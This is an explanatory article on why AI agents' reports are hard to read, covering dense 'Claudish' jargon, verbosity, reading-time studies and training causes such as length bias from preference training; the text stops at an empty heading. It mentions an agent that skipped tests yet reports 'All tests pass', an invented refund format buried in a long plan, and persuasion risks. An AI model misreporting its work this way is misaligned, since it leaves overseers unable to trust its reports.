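# Hard-to-read AI prose and how to audit the reports of AI agents for clarity

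## What a legible AI report is, and what readers complain of

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and predicts what comes next. It works in small units called tokens, each a short word or part of a word. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and predicts again from the longer text. After a few thousand rounds, it has written an essay, an answer or working software. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude both run on language models.

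*Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (Clark, Martin and Mahowald, 2026) describes a widespread sense that AI text has recently become harder to understand, and notes that academic researchers have so far paid the question little attention. Most evidence about readers' experience therefore comes from users' own accounts. Unclear prose matters most when an AI agent reports on a long job, because the person who asked for the work may have little else to judge it by.

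### Agents, traces and reports

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a search engine. The model writes a request, such as to open a file or run a program. The software around the model carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input. The model uses that result to write its next request, and this repeats until the model reports that the task is finished. Some developers use "agent" to mean only the surrounding software. For example, Lynch (2026), in *Why Are Coding Agents So Dumb?*, compares the model to a brain and the agent to a body. The broader usage covers both the model and the software, as in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which describes agents as systems that can act in the world with limited human oversight.

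An agent's trace is the full record of its steps, tool calls and results. An agent report is the message or document in which the agent tells the requester what it did, found or recommends. The requester is the person who set the task and has to act on the report.

The requester could in principle read the trace, but few people do, and Ethan Mollick's *what it feels like to work with mythos* (2026) illustrates why. Mollick asked Claude Fable 5, then a new model from Anthropic, to map how far a traveller can get from various cities in a given time. The agent worked for several hours, started other agents to help with the research, retrieved more than 2,200 specific flights along with rail schedules and road speeds, and made hundreds of small judgement calls. Mollick had no say in these choices, and although a transcript existed, he thought the process too long to be worth following. Another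 of his jobs, a program for comparing human and AI judgements of messy data, began with a 19-page design document and ran for nine and a half hours. He had spent one hour with the result when he wrote about it. He compares himself to a patron who commissions a work and judges what comes back.

In some jobs, a patron can inspect the work itself. Mollick noticed that the map contained only estimates for remote places such as Greenland, and his expertise let him spot errors in the data program. In many other jobs, such as finding out why sales fell or whether a program has a security hole, the report is the only product. Even when there is other work to inspect, a patron can hardly question a judgement call without knowing that the agent made it, and the report is the obvious place to learn that.

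### Two kinds of training

A model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of writing. Developers then train it further, in a stage called post-training. Much of this stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces responses, a procedure gives each one a score (the reward), and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) name two main forms of this reinforcement learning in *RLBFF*.

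In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's preferences between responses and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) defines the goal formally. The reward model gives each response *y* to a prompt *x* a single score, *r*(*x*, *y*), and training adjusts the language model to maximize the expected score. Training therefore uses human preferences only indirectly, because the score is a prediction of what a person would prefer.

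In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the model's answer. For a mathematics problem it can compare the answer with a known solution, and for code it can run unit tests, which are small programs that check whether a piece of software does what it should. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains that RLVR often focuses on mathematics and coding because such checks exist there. Even when answers are easy to check, developers still have to decide what else to reward, such as style or length. For tasks with no single right answer, they can write criteria and have another language model, called a judge model, score each response against them.

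A test of the final answer gives the same score whether or not a person could follow the explanation. Clark and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards right answers but not necessarily clarity.

### Too many words, and too few

Readers complain that some AI prose is verbose, with more words than they need for the purpose at hand, and that some is dense, with so much meaning in so few words that they have to unpack it. The two problems need different fixes.

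One text can suffer from both. Suppose that the nightly backup of a customer database has stopped, a requester asks an agent why, and the agent sends back the following two sentences (constructed for illustration):

> After looking carefully into the backup issue you raised and working through a number of possible explanations, I can now share a clear picture of what I found. Stale-lock gate tripped post-crash; cleared, nightly green, recurrence path still open.

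All four findings are in the 11-word second sentence, after a 28-word sentence that contains none. A crash left behind a file that marks a backup as still in progress, and the backup program will not start while that file exists. The agent deleted the file, and last night's backup then worked. The next crash will stop the backups again. Only this last finding requires a decision from the requester, and its wording, "recurrence path still open", is easy to miss.

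A patient reader can get through the verbose sentence and loses only time, though one who gives up early may miss what comes after it. Rereading the dense sentence doesn't help someone who has never heard of a lock file, because it doesn't explain "stale-lock gate". This is an information gap, meaning something the reader needs in order to understand or use the report but can't find in it or in what they already know.

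So "make it shorter" is a risky instruction, because it may well remove the first sentence and leave the second unchanged. People who work with coding agents every day run into both problems. They set character limits on the answers, and then they have to stop and ask what a phrase meant.

### Claudish

The dense style is nicknamed Claudish, after Claude. In the University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts*, the computer scientist Yuntian Deng explains that people use the name for the English of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and of other coding agents. He says it uses compact technical expressions, such as "gated on", "load-bearing" and "byte-identical", to state fairly complicated relationships very concisely. A release that is gated on a test cannot go ahead until the test succeeds. An assumption is load-bearing if the rest of an argument depends on it, as a building depends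 on a load-bearing wall. Two files are byte-identical if they contain exactly the same data.

Deng, who has built a translator for the style, does not think that these words are nonsense. He found that many of them were existing terms from technical fields and were just less familiar to him. Claude can draw on the precise terms of many professions at once, which an individual may not be able to do. If he is right, the style is hard to read partly because readers do not know the terms, and it should get easier with practice. He says that people who know the style can understand an agent's output immediately, without repeatedly asking for simpler language, and that he now catches himself using the expressions.

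This seems right for "byte-identical", which has an exact meaning that a reader can look up. It works less well for an example in *Ha nacido el "Claudés"*, an article from the Spanish technology site Xataka. According to the article, where a person would write that the data are correct but the format is hard to read, Fable 5 tends to open with a remark that "the honest shape is asymmetric" (translated from the Spanish), then give the plain statement, then close with "correctness achieved; legibility not". The ornate version has 21 words in the article's Spanish and the plain one has 11, so Claudish does not reliably save space. A reader can't look up those phrases in a technical dictionary, nor a label that an agent coined during its own work, since no community of experts ever used it.

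Only some readers get practice with the style. Xataka reports that asking Claude Code to rephrase every message uses tokens, which cost money, and that programmers find it cheaper to learn the style. One startup founder was considering a hiring test in which candidates would translate a paragraph of Claudish, on the theory that anyone who failed had not spent enough time with coding agents. Learning the style may make sense for a programmer who reads agents' messages all day, but a hospital manager who receives one agent report a month will never get the practice, and she may have to act on that report.

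### Legibility, auditability and truthfulness

Legibility is how well the intended reader can understand and use a text with the knowledge that reader has, so whether a report is legible depends on who the reader is. A report may be clear to the engineer who watched the agent work but make no sense to the director who pays for the work. This problem is common in revised documents. If an agent corrects a report by putting the word "Retracted" over a finding, anyone who read the first version knows what has changed, but a newcomer cannot tell who claimed what, or why it matters now. A report is also not legible if the requester understands every sentence about a backup but still cannot tell whether to do anything.

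Policy writing on agents often uses "legibility" more broadly, to cover all of an agent's planning and choice of tools, and asks whether operators, users and affected outsiders can understand it. In both senses, legibility differs from auditability, which means that authorised people can reconstruct and verify what an agent did. Auditability depends on logs that show which tools the agent called, the inputs and results of each call, and whether anyone could have altered the record afterwards. A complete log of 3,000 tool calls makes an agent auditable, but hardly any requester could use it. An agent can also produce a clear one-page summary that is no help to an investigator because nobody kept the log.

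Truthfulness is easy to confuse with legibility, because failures of either kind can leave the requester with the same false belief, and one sentence can contain both. A model is articulate if it can express itself precisely, in a form that people can read. It is truthful if it tends to report what it found accurately, look for more information where accuracy requires it, and avoid shading the account to serve some other goal. An agent that skipped four tests and writes "All tests pass" is articulate but untruthful. An agent that writes "suite green modulo the quarantined four" may be truthful, but a requester who doesn't know that "quarantined" tests are ones somebody has switched off will come away with much the same impression.

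### The safety case for clear reports, and the case against

Some people who work on AI safety think an AI's ability to explain things clearly is useful, and perhaps necessary, for keeping AI under human control. Their first reason concerns oversight of work that no person can check directly. One way to oversee such work is to have language models examine the behaviour of other language models, but as long as people remain in charge, a person has to understand what the examining model found. Stranger and more complicated behaviour requires a better explanation.

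A second reason is that clearer reports should delay handoff, the point at which people stop supervising some kind of work and leave it to AI. The pressure to hand over comes when human review is the slowest step, and a reviewer who needs an hour to decode a report becomes the slowest step sooner than one who needs ten minutes. This assumes that organisations use the saved time for review, but they could just as easily use it to run six times as many agents.

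The third reason is that a misleading report is stronger evidence of dishonesty when agents write well. Suppose that out of 100 reports that misled their readers, 90 did so through bad writing and 10 because the agent misrepresented its work. The chance that a misleading report is dishonest is then 10%. If better training cuts the 90 to 10 and changes nothing else, 20 misleading reports remain and the chance rises to 50%, so somebody should investigate when an articulate agent's report misleads.

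The same people also give reasons not to invest in articulacy. Work on it might lead towards superhuman persuasion, since getting a true point across to a particular reader takes similar skill to getting a false one accepted. A related objection is that when the truth is unwelcome, an articulate agent can state a comfortable falsehood as clearly as the truth, and a grader who scores only clarity cannot tell them apart. This is a serious objection to using clarity as the only test of a report, but a much weaker one to clarity itself, because an obscure report can also be false, and the falsehood is harder to detect.

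Another worry is that if agents explain themselves well, people will delegate more to them, AI will spread through the economy faster, and there may be less time to prepare for more powerful systems. This would work against the benefit claimed in the argument about handoff, and nobody has measured which effect is larger. Better writing is also a capability, and a safety argument for building one capability can become an excuse for building all of them. Defenders of the work accept that it advances both safety and capabilities, and that a safety benefit alone would not justify building every capability, but they reply that having both uses is no reason to stop.

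The evidence so far is mixed on whether the problem will go away as models improve. Clark and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 used hard-to-process constructions less than its predecessor, Opus 5, on nearly every measure. But Xataka dates the surge of Claudish to the arrival of Fable 5, which Mollick judged considerably better than every other public model he had used.

Nobody knows whether an AI can become much more articulate than a good human writer. The argument about overseeing very advanced systems may depend on that, but a requester with a broken backup needs only a report as clear as a competent colleague's note.

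## Which features of the text slow a reader down

Two sentences can report the same fact and take different amounts of effort to read. Psycholinguists, who study how people process language, have long tried to find out which wordings cause the extra effort. Clark and colleagues chose six of these wordings that they suspected language models overuse, and counted them in the output of 14 models. All six are features of single sentences, so they don't cover other problems that make a report hard to use, such as being too long or putting the main point too late.

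### Six kinds of difficult wording

People read a word faster when they could have guessed it. Researchers measure this with surprisal, −log *P*(word | the words before it), which is higher for less likely words. A simple way to find unexpected wording is to look for pairs of neighbouring words that never occur in a large collection of human text. Claude Opus 5 wrote in a coding session that "Every behavioral test was verified red against the original". Programmers call a failing test red, but few will have seen "verified red", so they have to work out that the agent probably ran its new tests on the old code to check that they failed. A plain version would be "I ran each new test on the original code, and each one failed, as it should."

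Readers also slow down when related words are far apart. In a school essay, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote "Projects completed on weekends, during school events, or over the summer could all count." Twelve words separate "projects" from "count", and the reader has to remember the noun until the verb comes. Linguists call this distance the dependency length. Long dependencies strain working memory, and speakers tend to avoid them. A clearer version puts the two words close together and the details after them: "Any project could count, whether students did it on a weekend, at a school event or over the summer."

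A relative clause describes a noun. In "the contractors that built the house", the noun is the subject of "built", and the words come in the usual English order. Readers find object relative clauses harder, such as "the house that the contractors built", where the object of "built" comes first. English also lets the writer drop "that", which removes the only sign that a clause is starting. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote of some tests that "the others check behaviour the old code never reached". The reader meets "behaviour" and "the old code" side by side and can't tell how they are related until the end. Restoring "that" fixes the problem: "the others check behaviour that the old code never reached".

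Noun stacks are common in agents' reports. GPT-5.6 Luna reported that it had "Fixed absolute dotfile backup path handling". (A dotfile is a settings file whose name begins with a dot.) Four nouns in a row follow "absolute", and the reader has to work out which of them belong together. "Absolute" describes "path", but only someone who already knows what an absolute path is will see that. "I fixed how the program handles absolute paths when it backs up dotfiles" is longer, but the reader doesn't have to guess. Clark and colleagues count only stacks of three or more nouns, because a pair such as "coffee shop" is easy to read. They cite the old newspaper headline "Squad Helps Dog Bite Victim" as a warning.

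A noun used as a verb can slow a reader down if the use is unfamiliar. "Bottle the whiskey" is ordinary English, but in Claude Fable 5's "calendar it", a reader may take "calendar" for a noun, find no verb, and have to reread the sentence. "Put it in your calendar" avoids the problem.

Finally, models often give a lifeless subject a verb that normally needs a living one. One model wrote "Puzzle patterns where this asymmetry bites". An asymmetry can't bite, so the reader has to look for another meaning. Clark and colleagues interpret "bites" as "causes an issue", but the reader still doesn't know what the issue is. "Puzzle patterns for which this asymmetry makes the program give a wrong answer" would be clear, if that is what the model meant.

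### How often models use them

The 14 models in Clark and colleagues' first experiment were four versions of Claude, three of GPT-5.6, the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, and five small versions of Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3. Twelve of them had one chat on each of ten everyday topics, such as whether to take up the guitar at 40, for a total of 120 chats. The nine larger models each looked for and fixed bugs in five public software projects, for a total of 45 coding sessions. All 14 wrote ten essays on each of seven school assignments, for a total of 980 essays. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, played the user in the chats and coding sessions.

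Clark and colleagues compared this text with human writing of roughly the same kind: film and television subtitles for chat, posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange for coding, and 2,934 high-scoring essays by American school students. But a model may use a rare word pair just because its subject is unusual, so they also controlled for meaning. They had a translation program turn each of the models' sentences into Japanese and back into English, which should change the wording but keep the meaning. If a feature becomes rarer after translation, the model could have said the same thing without it.

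| Feature | Model text compared with its own translation | Model text compared with human text |
|---|---|---|
| Rare word pairs | More in all three settings, for almost all of the nine larger models | More for all nine (essays only) |
| Lifeless subject, living verb | Largely the same pattern | More for all nine (essays only) |
| Noun used as verb | Largely the same pattern | No general excess reported (essays only) |
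| Object relative without "that" | Largely the same pattern | More for most of the nine in conversation |
| Three or more stacked nouns | More in chat and coding; in essays, a significant change for only two models | More for most of the nine in conversation |
| Long dependencies | Longer in chat and coding, but not in essays | Longer for most of the nine in conversation |

The models used object relatives *with* "that" less often than the translations did, so they tend to leave out the optional word rather than use all object relatives more often.

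Translation made very little difference to the text of the Llama models and the Olmo base model, which has only learned to predict text. It changed the text of the Olmo model that follows instructions more, and changed that of the Olmo model that reasons before it answers the most, as much as that of the leading commercial models. All three Olmo models are the same size, so size can't explain the differences between them, and training is the most likely cause.

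Claude Opus 5.5 improved on Opus 5, scoring lower in 19 of 21 comparisons (seven measures in each of the three settings). In eight of the comparisons, the two models' 95% intervals did not overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain those differences. The other differences are less certain, partly because each model did only five coding sessions.

### What these counts can show

Clark and colleagues counted wordings that had slowed readers down in earlier experiments, and inferred that text with more of those wordings is harder to read. They did not test any readers. The inference is reasonable, but the counts mix harmless cases with bad ones. Their examples include "mirrors real-world challenges" for nouns used as verbs, and "the cell phone policy you are considering" for object relatives without "that". Few adults would need to read either phrase twice. Clark and colleagues also note that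 object relatives give less trouble when the pattern is familiar.

The translation test is also weak, because translation programs tend to replace unusual wording with common wording, whoever wrote the original. A novelist's text would probably also lose some of its rare word pairs if it were translated into Japanese and back. Translating the human texts in the same way would show whether they change as much, but the appendix reports translations of the models' text only. Its checks with a second translation program and with Russian in place of Japanese don't solve this problem, because they also start from model text.

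Translation doesn't seem to flatten all text equally, since it changed the text from the small models (Llama and the earlier Olmo models) the least. Their text was also the closest to the student essays in word pairs and verbs, so translation would probably have changed the essays little too. Nobody has checked this, and the argument doesn't apply to subtitles or Stack Exchange posts.

The human texts are not perfect matches for the models' texts either. Film dialogue rarely covers topics like how to choose a savings account, and a person explaining that would also stack some nouns. Longer sentences have room for longer dependencies, so Clark and colleagues compared sentences of similar length. The most secure results are those for rare word pairs and inanimate subjects in the essays, because the students had the same assignments as the models and both comparisons point the same way.

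### Evidence from readers of contracts

Better evidence that wording affects comprehension comes from research on legal language. In *Poor writing, not specialized concepts, drives processing difficulty in legal language*, Martínez, Mollica and Gibson (2022) analysed about ten million words and found that contracts contain far more rare jargon, passive verbs and centre-embedded clauses than other English texts, which included film scripts, newspaper articles and academic papers, according to MIT News. A centre-embedded clause sits in the middle of another one, as in "The deposit that the tenant who signed the lease paid is refundable." A clearer version is "The tenant signed the lease and paid a deposit, which is refundable."

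Martínez and colleagues then tested 108 people, who remembered and understood less of contract excerpts with these features than of excerpts without them. This was true even of experienced readers. Centre-embedded clauses impaired memory more than the other features did. The researchers concluded that the load on working memory probably explains much of the difficulty of contracts, and that unfamiliar legal concepts explain less of it than lawyers tend to assume.

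People also excuse hard-to-read reports from AI agents by saying that technical work requires them. The contract study gives some reason to doubt this, but the features it examined in human-written contracts only partly overlap with those Clark and colleagues counted. Both studies include rare words and long dependencies, which centre-embedding produces. Nobody tested whether "calendar it" makes a clause harder to remember.

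### The noun-heavy style

Language models wrote densely before anyone complained of Claudish. *Do LLMs write like humans?* (Reinhart, Brown and colleagues, 2024) compared the grammar and rhetoric of models with those of people. According to the summary in *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025), the study covered 66 features, and models trained to follow instructions used nominalizations 1.5 to 2 times as often as people did and present participial clauses 2 to 5 times as often.

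Nominalizations and present participial clauses both let a writer leave something out. A nominalization is a noun made from a verb or adjective, such as "verification" from "verify". If an agent writes "after verification of the restored files", the requester can't tell who verified the files, or whether they still need to do it themselves. A present participial clause is built around an "-ing" verb, like "restoring the backup" in "The agent deleted the lock file, restoring the backup." The reader can't tell whether deleting the file restored the backup or whether the agent restored it separately.

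Later models have kept these habits. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that, in every type of writing, every model used more nominalizations and participial clauses than people did, except the Qwen models when they wrote stories. All the models also used longer words. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), essays by language models had 14% more nouns and 33% more adjectives than essays by people, and half as many pronouns.

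It is less clear whether language models overuse noun stacks. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) found that scientific text from language models was denser than human text in several ways, but that the human text contained more compounds. Scientists stacked nouns long before language models existed, so a model's use of noun stacks may seem low compared with scientific papers but excessive compared with film scripts. An auditor who counts noun stacks therefore needs human reports of the same kind for comparison.

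### Reading time: fewer words, slower words

In *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing*, Cekini, Biondi and colleagues (2026) estimated how long people would take to read human articles and AI versions of them. They asked GPT-5.6 Terra to rewrite 500 news articles, ten by each of 50 authors, in its own words, keeping the same facts and adding nothing. It refused four, which left 496 pairs.

Cekini and colleagues trained a prediction model on recordings of readers' eye movements, which show how long people look at each word. They then applied the model to both versions in each pair, without having anyone read them.

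| Average per article | Human original | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Length in words | 511.2 | 496.4 |
| Predicted reading time per word | 229.9 ms | 233.4 ms |
| Predicted reading time in total | 117.1 s | 115.6 s |
| Letters per word | 4.95 | 5.25 |
| Surprisal | 2.95 | 2.76 |

The rewrites were a little shorter, but each word took a little longer to read. In total the reader would save a second and a half out of nearly two minutes, which no one would notice.

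When Cekini and colleagues checked the prediction model against real eye movements on texts not used to train it, its estimate for a text was off by an average of 15 to 16 ms per word. The human and AI versions differ by only 3.5 ms per word. The result is still informative because errors in opposite directions largely cancel over 496 pairs, and an error that affects both versions of an article equally drops out of the comparison. The change in time per word averaged 1.57%, with a standard deviation of 2.91 percentage points, so the standard error of that average is about 0.13 points.

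Averaging over more pairs can't remove an error that always goes in the same direction. The prediction model was trained on data from people reading human prose. If it overestimates how much long words slow readers, its predicted times will be too long for nearly every rewrite, since the rewrites have longer words. The study therefore shows a small and consistent difference in *predicted* times. It can't show that a particular rewrite is slower to read, or that readers understood any of the rewrites less well. Cekini and colleagues say that the question needs human participants.

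The more Terra shortened an article, the more its predicted reading time per word tended to rise (the correlation between the change in length and the change in time per word was −0.458). Part of this may be arithmetic. Removing "that" from "the book that the professor wrote" raises the average time per word because "that" is short and quick to read, though the other words are no harder. But the rewrites that cut most also moved furthest towards long and uncommon words. Either way, cutting a report by a fifth will probably save its reader less than a fifth of the time.

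Readers may not notice these features. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), participants judged the human text more readable than the AI text only about 30% of the time. The experiment predates the recent complaints, and it measured impressions of readability rather than comprehension. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that AI prose is always harder to read.

### Why the same prose can be predictable and strange

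Cekini and colleagues found that the AI rewrites had lower surprisal, meaning more predictable words, while Clark and colleagues found more word pairs that were missing from a fixed collection of human writing. These findings can both be true because the two groups measured different things. Cekini and colleagues used a small language model to estimate each word's probability from all of the text before it, whereas Clark and colleagues checked only two or three neighbouring words at a time. In an article about heart disease, "infarction" is a rare word but easy to predict after "myocardial", and the pair could still be missing from a collection of film subtitles.

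The tasks also differed. Terra rewrote a journalist's article, which supplied the names, facts and quotations. In the chats and coding sessions, the models selected the content themselves over as many as 12 exchanges, and Clark and colleagues suspect that long exchanges encourage compression. The essays in their study, which the models wrote in reply to a single request, changed less in translation than the chats and coding sessions did. Rewriting a news story is closer to that single-request task.

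The choice of models also matters, because Cekini and colleagues studied only one version of GPT-5.6, and Clark and colleagues found large differences between model families. An agent's report at the end of a long coding session is much more like Clark and colleagues' material than like a rewritten news story, so their result is the better guide to what a requester will see. Their result also means that a low surprisal score is poor evidence that a report is easy to read.

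### Length and order

A text can avoid all six difficult wordings and still fail its reader. In *Your Claude Wrote a Spec. My Claude TLDR'd It*, the programmer Smith describes building a tool for his company's support staff that could, among other things, refund credit card payments. The company's data systems needed refunds in a particular format to match each one to the original purchase. Claude wrote a twenty-page plan for the tool and, on page twelve, made up a refund format. Smith read the parts he thought mattered and skimmed the rest. The format looked plausible and nobody questioned it. The team's test refunds then produced broken data, which the data team had to clean up.

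The plan presented a refund format that Claude had invented in the same way as everything the team had already agreed, so it didn't help Smith choose what to skip. He says he would have checked the format with the data team if he had read the whole plan, and nothing in his account suggests that page twelve was hard to read. A clumsy two-page plan that began with "I have assumed a refund format, please check it" would have served him better than the well-written twenty-page one.

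In *Asides on AI prose quality*, a discussion on the forum of the Julia programming language, one participant also complained that the information in AI text has no hierarchy, with too much emphasis on details and too little on the central ideas. He said that coding agents make him skim over fluff and then ask them to expand on the substance, which they have squeezed into "one obtuse word". A short, grammatical summary can still keep the wrong part of a text, as happened when another participant used a language model to reduce an earlier version of his complaint to one sentence. The sentence was mostly about length, and he objected that this was not his point, though he admitted that he had not put it very precisely the first time.

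Experiments on the length of AI answers are scarce. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 24 people 15 reasoning problems, each with an AI answer of 42 to 150 words, and asked whether the answer was correct. In seven of the answers, the researchers had changed the conclusion but not the reasoning, so a careful reader could notice the mismatch. People rejected these wrong answers an estimated 25% of the time when they were short, 54% when they were of medium length and 31% when they were long. Length made less difference for correct answers, which people accepted 72%, 81% and 80% of the time.

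The numbers are too uncertain to support a rule that medium-length answers are best, though the idea is plausible, since a very short answer gives the reader little reasoning to check and a long one takes more patience. The 95% intervals for wrong answers overlap, running from 13% to 42% (short), 36% to 71% (medium) and 17% to 49% (long). With seven wrong answers across three groups, each group has only two or three problems on average, so a single problem with an obvious error could account for much of the peak. "Long" in this experiment also meant at most 150 words, about the length of one of the longer paragraphs in a report.

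Larger studies have looked at real conversations, where nobody controls the length. In *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand*, Wang, Bilal and Zaman (2026) analysed more than 84,000 conversations about money and health, shared voluntarily by ChatGPT and Gemini users. They looked for two signs of trouble: repeated requests and complaints that an answer was confusing. Neither length, readability nor variety of vocabulary had a fixed relationship with these signs. In both subjects, a more varied vocabulary went with fewer repeated requests when answers were short, but this advantage shrank as answers grew longer. Wang and colleagues suggest that readers have something like a budget for complexity, so a demand that is harmless in a short answer may be too much in a long one.

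Their method can only detect trouble that the user notices. It would not have detected the problem with Smith's refund format, because he didn't know he had missed anything. Agent reports probably produce many such cases, since the requester has seldom read the trace. People also repeat a request when they understood the answer but didn't like it.

*Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) found a clearer link with length. Each additional 100 words in an AI tutor's reply was associated with about 20% lower odds that the student showed understanding in the next turn, and about 10% higher odds that the student was confused again. If half of the students would otherwise have understood, 20% lower odds means that about 44% do. The researchers did not vary the length of replies, and a tutor may well write more to a student who is already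 lost, so the confusion might have led to the longer replies.

The same study found that students were more likely to understand replies that elaborated a point concretely, even after the researchers controlled for length. If that holds for agent reports, a word limit could make a report harder to understand if the agent drops a clarifying example to meet it.

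## Why models write this way

Researchers and users have proposed several causes for the habits that readers complain about, and the evidence ranges from controlled experiments to guesses.

| What the reader notices | Proposed cause | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Long answers to easy and hard questions alike | Reward models that prefer longer answers | Experiments on small models in 2023 |
| Vagueness, repetition or lists of alternatives at particular points | The model is unsure of the answer | Correlations in short answers and in reasoning |
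| Clipped sentences with optional words missing | A penalty on length during training | One experiment on a very small model |
| Labels that make sense only to someone who saw the work | Judge models that read the whole trace, writing for other agents, long runs | Users' observations and conjecture |
| Accounts of what changed, where the reader needs the result | Training on code edits | Conjecture |

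One habit can have several causes, so an auditor should treat these as first guesses.

### How preference training came to reward length

If the reward model in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) gives two answers the scores *r*₁ and *r*₂, it predicts that people will prefer the first answer with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(*r*₂ − *r*₁)). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a one-point lead for the first answer gives 73%.

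In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) examined how much of the improvement from this training came only from longer answers. They used versions of Llama with 7 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and three sets of preferences. WebGPT contains people's choices between answers to general questions. Stack contains pairs of technical answers from Stack Exchange, ranked by users' votes. RLCD contains conversations in which a language model wrote both answers, one of them under instructions meant to make it worse.

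| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer before RLHF, in tokens | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average answer after RLHF, in tokens | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain left when answers are of similar length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Wins against the starting model, trained with the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Wins against the starting model, trained for length only | 56% | 59% | 64% |

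Singhal and colleagues isolated the effect of length by sorting answers into 20-token length ranges and comparing rewards before and after training within each range. On WebGPT, almost none of the reward gain remained, so nearly all of the apparent improvement came from longer answers. The Stack answers kept more of their gain, probably in part because they were already near the maximum length when training began.

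The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula, 1 − |length/*L* − 1|, where *L* is a target length. For WebGPT the target was 156 tokens, so regardless of content, an answer of 156 tokens scored 1 and an answer half as long scored 0.5. Models trained with this formula beat the starting models about as often as models trained with the real reward models did.

The judges in these contests were language models that imitated human raters. Even if they favoured length themselves, that can't fully explain the results. When Singhal and colleagues picked the longest of eight answers from the starting WebGPT model, those answers averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of the time. Answers from the model trained on the length formula averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suspect that a limit on how far the model could drift from its starting point ruled out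 easy filler such as repetition, so the model had to write fuller descriptions.

The preference data favor longer answers only slightly. Always picking the longer answer would match 55.7% of the choices in WebGPT, 59.6% in Stack and 63.1% in RLCD. The reward models exaggerated this preference. Among eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between length and score was 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67, respectively. For most pairs, the reward models' predictions stayed close to 50% throughout training. The pairs they learned to predict confidently were mostly ones in which the longer answer had won, and their confident mistakes were mostly on pairs in which it had lost. Length was apparently easier to learn than the other reasons for preferring an answer.

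Singhal and colleagues also tried removing pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often. This worked well on Stack, where the trained model's answers averaged 148 tokens, fewer than before training, and the judges preferred them to the standard model's answers 57% of the time. The correlation barely changed on RLCD, and the reward model became little better than chance on WebGPT.

This is good evidence that preference training can cause verbosity, since the researchers changed the reward and measured the effect on length. But the models were small and developers have had three years to correct the bias, so an auditor can't use this evidence to estimate how much of a 2026 report's length comes from preference training.

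Training on worked reasoning can also lengthen ordinary answers. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes an attempt to make a chat model reason at greater length by adding long worked solutions to its training examples. Increasing the share of these solutions raised the model's science and mathematics scores, but also led to excessive reflection, internal monologue and backtracking in its answers. An agent report with the same problem would go through discarded theories before stating the finding.

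Extra words don't always make answers better. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) compared a concise vision-language model with two wordier ones. One of the wordier models reasoned step by step, and its advantage in accuracy shrank as the models grew. The other didn't reason step by step and was never more accurate than the concise model. For image captions, a benchmark that measures how much a caption covers favoured long lists of details, while one that measures how much of a caption is correct penalised them.

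### Padding when the model is unsure

People who don't know an answer often talk around it. Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024), in *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, found something similar in 14 language models and called it verbosity compensation. They chose questions whose correct answers had at most three tokens, told the models to be as concise as possible, and counted any longer answer as verbose. GPT-4o gave verbose answers 29.39% of the time, averaged over five datasets. The 50.40% in the abstract is its rate on one of these datasets, which has questions about books and film scripts. Asked for the size of a dataset, one model wrote "It is very large" when the answer was 3029. Other answers repeated the question or listed several possibilities.

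On average, verbose answers scored about 12 percentage points lower than concise ones on a measure of how much of the correct answer's wording appears in the response. This measure favours longer responses, so the real gap may be larger. In a few cases, verbose answers scored higher. Claude 3 Haiku, for example, scored 9 points higher on one dataset when it was verbose.

Zhang and colleagues also estimated the uncertainty of four of the models and found that it rose with answer length in all four. They suggest that when uncertainty is low, the first token of the real answer is far more probable than the alternatives. When it is high, no informative token stands out, and the model picks a safe one, such as the first word of the question. A sentence usually can't end there, so the model has to keep writing.

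The three-token threshold is so strict that even "Pistacia has more species" counts as verbose. Hard questions could also cause both longer answers and more errors, even if uncertainty doesn't lead models to pad their answers.

Later work on reasoning models deals with part of this objection. *ShorterBetter* (2025) tested two small models ten times on each of 150 mathematics problems and kept the problems that a model sometimes solved and sometimes failed. On the same problem, wrong attempts averaged 5,541 more tokens than right ones for one model and 5,910 more for the other. Differences in difficulty between problems can't explain this gap, although a model that makes a mistake may need more tokens to reach any answer.

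Two studies also link length to error. In *U-Space* (2026), the median wrong attempt was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median right one, depending on the benchmark, but the ranges overlapped too much for length to show whether a single attempt was right. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) tested eight models on competition mathematics. Given one right and one wrong answer, choosing the shorter would identify the right one 84% to 93% of the time. The effect was just as strong in models without training in reasoning, but it was weaker in every model on other kinds of questions.

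Other results are mixed. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025), most models did slightly better when they reasoned for longer, and Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 0.50 in its shortest quarter of attempts to 0.58 in its longest. *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs* (2025) found that the link between words per step and success varied by model.

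All five studies measured the length of answers to test questions, and none measured padding in reports. If the same mechanism applies to reports, the location of the padding should help an auditor identify its cause. A length bias from preference training should make the whole report longer, while uncertainty should produce vague or repetitive wording in the passages where the agent was uncertain. A rambling paragraph in an otherwise concise report is therefore a good place to start checking.

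### Density from a length penalty

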